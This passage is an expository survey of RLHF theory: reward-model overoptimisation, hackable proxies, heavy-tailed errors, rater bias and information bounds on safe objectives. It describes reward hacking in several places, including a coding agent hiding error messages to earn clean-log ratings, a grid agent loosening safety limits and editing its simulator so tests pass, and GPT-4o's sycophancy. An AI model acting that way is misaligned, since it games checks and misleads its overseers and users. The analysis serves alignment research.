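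The remedy is a pessimistic method, which considers every set of weights consistent with the data, within a margin of error, instead of only the best-fitting set. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case. A single comparison gives little information about the rewrite, so patches 1 and 2 have a poor worst case. The value of comments is well established because comments are the only difference between those two patches. With enough data, the method settles on patch 4, which no rater saw. Coverage therefore depends on features, and the raters need not have seen the exact answers.

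For the pessimistic method, Zhu and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most the same square-root expression multiplied by a coverage factor, which grows when the comparisons contain little information about the best policy's answers. Halving the guaranteed shortfall therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They extend the analysis to comparisons of whole sequences of actions, which are closer to the work of a coding agent.

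The assumption about the model class is the hardest to meet in practice. Developers usually train the whole reward network, so its features are not fixed. For nonlinear rewards, the paper's bound has an extra term that does not shrink with more comparisons, and the paper leaves removing it as an open problem. The paper's pessimistic method may also be impossible to run directly on a neural network. The paper suggests that the KL penalty has a similar effect because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover.

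### Guarantees for tuning under a KL penalty

Later work counts the KL penalty as part of the objective. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that the data needed for a shortfall of at most ε can then grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². At that rate, cutting the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about ten times the data instead of a hundred times. The faster rate requires that the data cover the best policy, and the paper proves that this requirement cannot be dropped. Its main theorems assume that raters give noisy numerical scores, and an extension covers comparisons.

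One measure of coverage is C, the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all prompts and answers. In the example with answers A and B, C is 2.5 when β = 1 and 9 when β = 0.25. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle the matter almost completely for problems with S prompts, A possible answers and numerical scores. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to

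SAC/(βn) under a strong penalty, and √(SAC/n) under a weak one.

As long as the strong-penalty formula applies, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises C/β from 2.5 to 36, so the same guarantee needs about fourteen times as much data. But the formula does not give a usable estimate of how much data a language model needs, because it depends on the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. More general theorems replace the number of answers with a measure of how varied the reward functions under consideration are, but they assume that the true reward is one of those functions.

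Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, work with comparisons throughout and do not use pessimism. They rely on the fact that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy cannot make any answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start. Their results also cover raters who do not follow Bradley–Terry, including those who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function fits such a cycle, so the goal becomes a policy that does at least as well as any other when the two are compared, after accounting for the penalty. However, the bound grows with e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.25 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The results still require the true pattern of preferences to be among the candidates.

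All these results measure the shortfall after subtracting the penalty. In the example with β = 1, a policy that gives the less popular answer three-quarters of the time has no shortfall. For a company that cares only about the reward, these theorems guarantee less than the fast rate suggests.

Coverage can fail in two ways, which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats as separate factors. The prompts may differ from those in the comparisons, as when engineers compared patches for small scripts and the agent now works on a database. Tuning also tends to change the policy, so its answers to familiar prompts may differ from the ones that were compared. Collecting new judgements while the policy changes can help. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with data gathered this way, the total shortfall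 grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, without any assumption about coverage.

Long tasks are harder, and the best earlier upper bound on the data needed for multi-step tasks grew with the seventh power of the number of steps, according to *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026). Doubling the length of a task multiplies that bound by 128. Such a bound may overstate the data actually needed, but it gives little assurance to a company whose agent takes hundreds of steps.

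Even if every assumption holds, these theorems reach a conclusion about the raters' preferences as the model represents them, because the "true reward" is defined as the one behind the raters' choices. When engineers overlook a bug, more of their comparisons only help the reward model learn the oversight more precisely. Wang describes a similar problem in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered its users, and compares it to social media feeds that recommend whatever people liked before.

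### Where the judgements come from

The guarantees are about the raters' preferences, so it matters who or what the raters are. The theorems usually treat human raters as a single rater with one reward function and some noise. A 75 per cent preference for B could mean that each engineer has a 75 per cent chance of choosing it, or that three quarters of them always do. The fitted reward is the same in both cases, but in the second it does not describe any individual engineer.

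Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The loss and the tuning step stay the same, but the guarantee now concerns the AI rater's preferences. AI judgements are easier to collect in large numbers and on the policy's latest outputs, which helps with coverage. However, they may fit the Bradley–Terry model less well. If an AI rater always chooses B, the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows, so no finite difference fits best. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by capping the size of the weights, but their bound worsens exponentially as the cap rises. Repeating a question to a perfectly consistent rater also doesn't average out its mistakes.

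Developers often give an AI rater its instructions in a written document. Anthropic's constitution, for example, is a list of principles for its models. Wang gives an example from Anthropic's 2022 work in which a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the model agrees. The developers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its answer and rewrite it, and the new version advises against the break-in. Anthropic first trained the model on such revisions, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model built from AI comparisons. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. According to Wang, AI systems use both documents as rubrics to evaluate and criticise answers and to produce training data.

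A written document is a partial return to hand-written specification, this time in ordinary language. People outside the company can read it and object to it, but the AI rater still has to decide what "harmful" covers in each case. The theorems cover only the step from the rater's choices to the policy, so they don't guarantee that those choices follow the document. They also assume that the true reward stays fixed, but OpenAI keeps revising the Model Spec, so comparisons that a rater made under one version may be wrong under the next.

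A rubric can also be specific to a task. For the coding agent, the company might award three points for keeping every lock, two for checking the length of inputs and one for readable names, and use the total as the reward. The rater then gives scores directly, so the Bradley–Terry assumption is no longer needed, and the setting is closer to that of the main theorems of Zhao and colleagues. But someone has to choose the items and their weights, and the rubric can leave something out, as a test suite can.

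## Where the guarantees of reward models stop

The theorems about learned rewards require the true reward to be among the candidates and the data to cover the best policy's answers. Real reward models rarely meet either condition exactly, which leaves developers with two separate problems. First, a reward model that is right about nearly all answers can still steer tuning towards the few it gets wrong. Second, people's judgements may fit several objectives equally well, in which case even a model that predicts them perfectly does not show which objective people intended.

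### How the true reward rises and then falls

Researchers had often seen policies get worse as their reward-model scores rose, but human judgements were too expensive for anyone to trace the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the policies had actually improved.

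Keeping the highest-scoring of n answers, a method called best-of-n, moves the policy a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is a gain of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and cuts the gain to 0.75, although the proxy score is higher. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

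For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). This formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so developers can infer little about a safe KL limit for one method from a safe limit for the other.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak gold reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from tuning and peaked at almost the same KL distance. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

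Developers can also collect fresh judgements and retrain the reward model as they go. Suppose they split a distance d into k equal stages, with α and β staying the same at each. The gain becomes

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

A second stage adds 0.69βd and a third adds 0.41βd, so each extra round of feedback adds less than the last.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model, and the fit was good. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. An evaluator with more reasoning ability is not necessarily more robust to overoptimisation either, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in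 the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

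σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The expected best of m independent normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give the policy no information about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones among those 2M. A KL budget of K sets a similar limit, because it allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. Developers should therefore let K grow with ln(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data increases the possible gain by about 37 per cent.

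Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Over that same range of M, the highest true reward achievable with the smallest proxy rose in line with √(ln M), which explained 99.2 per cent of the variation. Plain ln M fitted almost equally well for that proxy, at 99.0 per cent, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. The trend held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. But they selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human ratings.

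### Proxies that nobody can hack

Developers would not need to find the peak if they had a proxy that was safe to optimize indefinitely. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

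In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because a choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room included.

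The example works because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Once policies can involve chance, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The argument is simplest for an agent that can flip a weighted coin at the start of a task to choose which policy to follow throughout. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and both are scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.45, and otherwise the worst, earns 0.45 on both scales. If a third policy, caching results, earns 0.3 in true reward and 0.6 on the proxy, switching from the coin flip to caching raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Whenever the scales disagree about a policy, a coin flip that scores between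 the two values creates the same conflict, so the proxy is unhackable only if the scales agree on every policy.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not help. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so a finite list is a poor description of the policies it can produce.

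The definition is so strict that a proxy is hackable if it disagrees even slightly with the true reward about two policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that holds no matter how, or how hard, developers optimise. Skalse and colleagues advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it.

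### Low error and high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on answers like those in its training data, but they care about regret, which is how much worse the tuned policy does on the intended objective than the best available policy. Low error on the data does not ensure low regret.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the coding agent's patches removes a safety check in a way that looks like a brilliant speedup. The reward model gives these patches 10, and their true reward is −10. Half of the remaining patches are good and half are poor, with true rewards of 1 and −1, and the reward model scores them all correctly. Its average error is 20/10,000, or 0.002, and its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the true rewards. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives the following results:

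| | Starting policy | Tuned with β = 2 | Tuned with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches without the safety check | 0.01% | 1.3% | 59% |
| Average score | 0.0 | 0.59 | 6.2 |
| Average true reward | 0.0 | 0.33 | −5.6 |

The best available policy always writes good patches and earns 1, so the regret with β = 1 is 6.6. With β = 2, the same reward model is useful. The company could not tell from the average error which penalty was safe, because the answer depends on how wrong the model's scores are for patches that almost never appear in its test data.

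In general, if the average error is ε and the starting policy gives an answer with probability q, the error on that answer can be as large as ε/q. A low average error therefore limits the regret only if it is low compared with the probability of the rarest answer that tuning might favour. A language model has far too many possible answers for any realistic test to show that the average error is that low.

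### Errors with heavy tails

The flawed patches had a fixed score of 10, so a strong enough penalty kept them rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty of any strength fails under some patterns of error. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

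If the starting policy's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any target there is a policy whose average reward exceeds it and whose KL divergence from the starting policy is as small as one likes. The policy gives answers with rewards above some very high threshold t slightly more often, with probability c/t. This raises the average reward by roughly c or more, at a cost in KL divergence of about

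(c/t) ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

Suppose c = 10 and the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the policy gives such answers 1 per cent of the time and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 answers and the divergence is 0.0003. If the tail were light, with a chance of e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay close to 10 whatever the threshold, because extreme answers would be so rare to begin with that making them more common would require a large change in the policy's distribution.

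When the heavy tail comes from the errors and V has a light tail, such a policy is little more useful than the one it started from, because so small a change cannot raise V much. Almost all its answers are ordinary, and a few have extremely high scores. Capping the reward prevents this, but the cap can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would ignore very large gains and losses.

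They also prove a positive result. If X and V are independent, both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then the true value achieved by the best policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens. It is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality instead of being independent of V. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and scores are exact for very good and very bad answers but have zero-average errors for middling ones, with twice the spread of V. The very highest scores then nearly all belong to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting for them brings the average true value back to zero.

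Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1 per cent of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both models are small by 2026 standards. Light tails and independent errors also would not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent, so that answers with the most inflated scores also tend to be bad.

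In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a broader conclusion from related theorems. These show that further optimisation keeps helping if the true value has a heavier tail than the error, but that as the error's tail becomes heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Nobody can measure the error's tail without writing down the true value, which nobody can do, so developers cannot tell in advance when optimisation will stop helping. Maier and colleagues therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. Marklund and colleagues reach a related conclusion about limiting capability, using a model of how much information an objective needs. The fitted curves partly answer the argument that developers cannot predict this point. They located the peak, but in experiments where a gold model could score every answer. A company that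 relies on people would have to keep buying new judgements of its latest policy to know whether it had passed the peak.

### What a correlated proxy can guarantee

Ensuring that optimisation leaves a policy no worse than it started is a weaker goal than finding an unhackable proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when optimising a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy, such as the language model before tuning. The proxy need only have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy.

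In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. When trained to maximise the proxy, the cars learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic flows freely on the motorway while everyone on the ramps waits. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in their driving gave no evidence of how blocking the ramps would affect journey times.

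Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy that never does what the base policy would never do,

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is calculated from the ratio of how often each action occurs in each situation under the new policy to how often it occurs there under the base policy. χ² is the average of that ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

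In the patch example, r is 0.98 and both standard deviations are very close to 1. With β = 2, χ² is about 1.9 and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.32, close to the actual gain of 0.33. With β = 1, χ² is about 3,500 and the bound is −5.6, so it guarantees no improvement, and there is none. The KL divergence rises only from 0.16 to 4.9 between the two policies because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio. χ² grows with the ratio itself, which makes it much more sensitive to behaviour that used to be rare.

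This answers part of the criticism of proxies. A developer can measure the proxy's gain and estimate χ², and if the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has gone up even though nobody can compute it. But r also depends on the true reward, so the developer has to estimate r from a sample of trusted judgements. The theorem also does not guarantee that any policy has a positive bound. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on the same definition with a theorem that rules out this kind of hacking for a proxy corrected by feedback.

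Long tasks need a different kind of penalty. Tuning normally penalises changes in the choice of action at each step, but small changes can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by that measure and still pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action choices can give a guarantee like theirs. Their χ² penalty compares how often situations arise under the tuned and base policies. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but not for a coding agent that takes hundreds of steps.

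The researchers compared the penalties in several simulations and in reward-model tuning, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward. These are the median true rewards, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Reward-model tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
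| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet optimizing any of them without a penalty led to a much worse policy. The χ² penalty did best in all four columns of the table, although its lead in reward-model tuning is smaller than the spread between repeated runs with the KL penalty. The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which would be harder for a company to pick without access to the true reward.

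### Choices that fit more than one objective

The judgements are assumed to be correct in all of these results. In the experiments, the gold model's scores are the truth by definition, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Real raters can make choices that differ from what they want.

Suppose an engineer chooses patch B over patch A three times in four. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a reward for B that is 1.1 higher than A's. Her choices fit equally well if A's reward is 1.1 higher and she tends to choose what she doesn't want. The chance of choosing B is σ(k(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward and k is positive if she tends to choose what she wants and negative if she tends to choose what she doesn't. Reversing the sign of both k and r leaves this chance unchanged. More comparisons cannot separate the two explanations, because both give the same probability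 for every choice she could make. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much either, since the formulas differ only by two minus signs. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann make this point in their 2018 paper "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", which Gao and colleagues cite.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people usually choose what they prefer, by fixing k as positive. This rules out the perverse engineer but not ordinary biases. If long explanations impress the engineers, their choices depend on r + b, where b is the boost from length, and the comparisons cannot separate the two. A difference of 1.1 could come entirely from quality, entirely from length, or from a patch that is worse by 0.5 but gets a boost of 1.6. Tuning then favours length, and Gao and colleagues report that optimised policies gave very long answers where people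 would have preferred short ones.

Developers can break the tie with further assumptions or other kinds of evidence. They might compare explanations of equal length, or check a sample of the engineers' choices against how the patches later performed. If later performance is a fair measure of quality, developers can estimate the bias from the difference between the two results, but they need grounds other than the comparisons for assuming that it is fair. More fundamentally, Maier and colleagues question whether one person's preferences form a consistent objective at all, since experiments show people systematically violating the axioms of expected utility.

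### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also be wrong about what they are comparing, even when they choose exactly as they intend. Researchers used human feedback on video clips to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

A coding agent can do something similar with its logs. Suppose that 80 per cent of its patches work and that engineers see only the final log. A working patch is worth 1, a visible failure is worth 0 because the engineers send it back, and a hidden failure is worth −1 because it reaches users. The engineers score a clean log 1 and a log with errors 0.

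| | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports every failure | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The agent suppresses error messages | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Tuning with a reward model that predicts these ratings perfectly leads towards the second policy. The same set-up can also reward wasted effort, since an agent may gain by filling its logs with reassurance that prevents unfounded doubts among the engineers.

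If the company knows that its engineers see only the log, it can adjust for that when interpreting their ratings. It might mark down every clean log to allow for hidden failures, but this would also penalise real successes. If a working patch and a broken one leave identical logs, the company can't tell them apart from the ratings, however it interprets them.

Giving raters more information is the more direct remedy. The company can show engineers the full record of commands, rerun each patch on a clean machine, or use a second AI system to look for suppressed errors. Gao and colleagues mention a general version of this idea, recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI systems they have already trained to help evaluate the next ones. They say it can narrow the gap between labels and intent but has theoretical limits. Showing raters more removes the failures it exposes, but the agent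 may still gain from whatever they can't see.

### Raters who disagree

Suppose each engineer knows exactly what happened and chooses according to her own preferences, but they want different things. Patch A makes the program faster by removing an interface for plug-ins. For 60 per cent of the engineers, A is better than patch B by 3 units of reward. For the other 40 per cent, who depend on plug-ins, B is better by 8. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4.

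If each engineer follows the Bradley–Terry model, those in the larger group choose A 95 per cent of the time, and those in the smaller group almost always choose B. Pooling the comparisons gives

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.57,

so A wins 57 per cent of them. The fitted reward puts A ahead by about 0.29, and tuning favours the patch with the lower average value. This happens because a probability cannot exceed 1. An engineer who wants B by 8 units picks it only slightly more often than one who wants it by 4, so the pooled choices lose most of the information about how much people care.

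The company can record who made each choice, fit a separate reward for each engineer or group, and then combine the rewards with an explicit rule. The choice between A and B then depends on the rule. Maximising the average selects B. Protecting whoever loses most also selects B, because the smaller group loses 8 under A, while the larger group loses 3 under B. Majority rule selects A, and so does the head-to-head criterion of Wu and colleagues if the KL penalty is ignored. Unlike that criterion, averaging requires a measure of how strong each preference is. It also assumes that one engineer's unit is worth the same as another's, which comparisons cannot establish.

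With an explicit rule, people can at least see and dispute a choice that pooling hides. Maier and colleagues point out that people and cultures disagree even about what counts as truthful or ethical, and they mention proposals to choose a common objective democratically. That would give the company a reason for using one rule over another, though the people who lose out may still object.

### The GPT-4o update

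In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

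Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the evaluations and the live comparison. No evaluation used to approve the release measured sycophancy.

Both kinds of failure may have played a part. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer when it appeared, before they could see the results of following bad advice. Training harder on that signal would then have widened the gap between pleasing people and helping them. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it remains uncertain how much the ratings contributed. The live comparison could not easily have caught the problem, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward.

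OpenAI said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try updates before general release. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measured results looked good.

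## How much information a safe objective must contain

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could add an evaluation for sycophancy because it knew what to look for. A system that optimises harder may reach outcomes that nobody has thought of, and an objective fixed in advance has to rank those correctly too. Several recent results concern how much information about people's wishes this takes. They apply whether the objective is a test suite, a reward model or a formula.

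### Two baselines and a definition of catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues model a designer, an agent and an environment. An outcome is a whole history, which for a coding agent includes future requests, incoming data and the logs from running the software. The designer's true reward r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, and the environment ρ* gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward r̂ without knowing ρ*. The agent learns ρ* and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

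Both rewards depend only on outcomes, which makes them consequentialist in the paper's terms. The theorems don't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as a reward for imitating an engineer.

A catastrophe is an expected true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between two baselines. The first, the contemporary value V₀, is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about r* or ρ*. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The second, the primordial value V̄, is the best expected true reward from expertly maximising a reward function that contains no information about r* or ρ*. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random network might make the world uninhabitable for people.

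In the paper's coding example, a utility company uses an agent to maintain the software that runs an energy grid, and rewards it for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so the code still passes. An agent that did nothing would leave the grid as people run it now, and one that acted at random would almost never get a change accepted.

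The definition is relative, so for a less important program, falling below the threshold might only mean that the company would have been better off without the agent.

### A lower bound on the bits

The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r*. If the agent builds the proxy from a fixed-length message sent by the designer, the message must be at least I(r*; r̂) bits long. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so a reward model that learned about r* only from n such choices has at most n bits of information about r*.

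Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on this quantity for any proxy that keeps the expected true reward at or above V†:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p.

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be the real one. The bound uses p, the attainability of the most attainable outcome. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the best uninformed reward function. The KL factor d compares two weighted coins:

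d(v ‖ q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

The proof is easiest to follow in a toy case, where every outcome is worth either 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe) and is safe with probability q, independently of the others:

1. Suppose each outcome is attainable with probability p. We can model this by giving every outcome one of L = 1/p labels at random and then drawing one label. Only outcomes with that label are attainable.
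2. The agent knows which label came up and picks the outcome with that label that scores highest on the proxy. The designer fixed the proxy before the draw, so it needs a good top choice for every label.
3. A top choice made without any information is safe with probability q. Raising that probability to v takes at least d(v ‖ q) bits about the outcomes with that label.
4. Rewards are independent, so information about one label is no help with another, and the costs add up. Because d is convex, the total is at least L times d(v ‖ q), where v is now the average over all labels.

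Suppose V† is 0.5 and the baseline V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. The KL factor is then

0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits.

With an attainability of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The other entries in this table use the same formula:

| Attainability | Bits needed, baseline 0.01 | Bits needed, baseline 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| One in a thousand | 2,300 | 9,000 |
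| One in a million | 2.3 million | 9.0 million |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion | 9.0 trillion |

Storing 2.3 million bits is easy because they take up less than 300 kilobytes. Collecting them from people is harder, because it would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, 23 times as many as Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled. The same bound applies to a formula. A page of 3,000 characters holds at most 24,000 bits, unless the formula refers to information kept somewhere else.

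In the table, attainability affects the total far more than the baseline does. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger totals, because describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes and a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying some safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing it in full. For the KL factor alone to reach a terabyte, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The argument that a safe objective requires a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends mostly on how unlikely any given outcome is to be attainable.

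### When outcomes resemble one another

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that deleting the customer database on Monday is bad would not help predict whether deleting it on Tuesday is bad. In real objectives, the rewards of different outcomes are not independent, and reward models are useful because they generalise.

A second theorem allows for an extreme form of generalisation. It assumes that the outcomes fall into known groups, that all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and that rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much. Suppose each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. Then a group is no more attainable than any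 of its members, and the bound stays as high as before.

That argument works for narrow groups. With a broad group, the agent may almost always be able to achieve it, even though nobody could predict which of its members will occur. If the company could define a group such as "the program gives the right answers and nothing else changes", and the agent could nearly always achieve it, p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to about 2.3 bits. The difficulty would then be defining the group so that everything in it is acceptable. This is hard even for ordinary software, where some changes pass every test and still break the program. The paper leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

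Two other assumptions matter. The first is that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. People may have come to want things partly because they can get them, which would make the designer's task easier. The second is that the agent knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of the proxy. But developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it, but they leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

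### Goldilocks' Law

A proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent does not push it too far. Marklund and colleagues call this result Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the best policies available without any information. An agent under optimisation pressure λ chooses a distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀).

This is the objective for tuning under a KL penalty, with λ = 1/β. The theorem assumes finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in P₀ differ in true value. Then for any positive number of bits K, there is a proxy with at most K bits and a pressure λ for which the agent does better than V₀.

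To prove it, the researchers take the proxy r̂ = ηr* + noise, where η can be as small as they like. At λ = 0, the agent just follows P₀. As λ starts to rise, the agent shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores. The noise has no effect on the true value on average, while the small contribution from r* raises it at a rate of

η × (average variance of true value among the policies in P₀).

If two starting policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01, and with η = 0.1 the true value initially rises by about 0.001 per unit of λ. A weaker proxy gives a smaller initial gain, but it is always positive.

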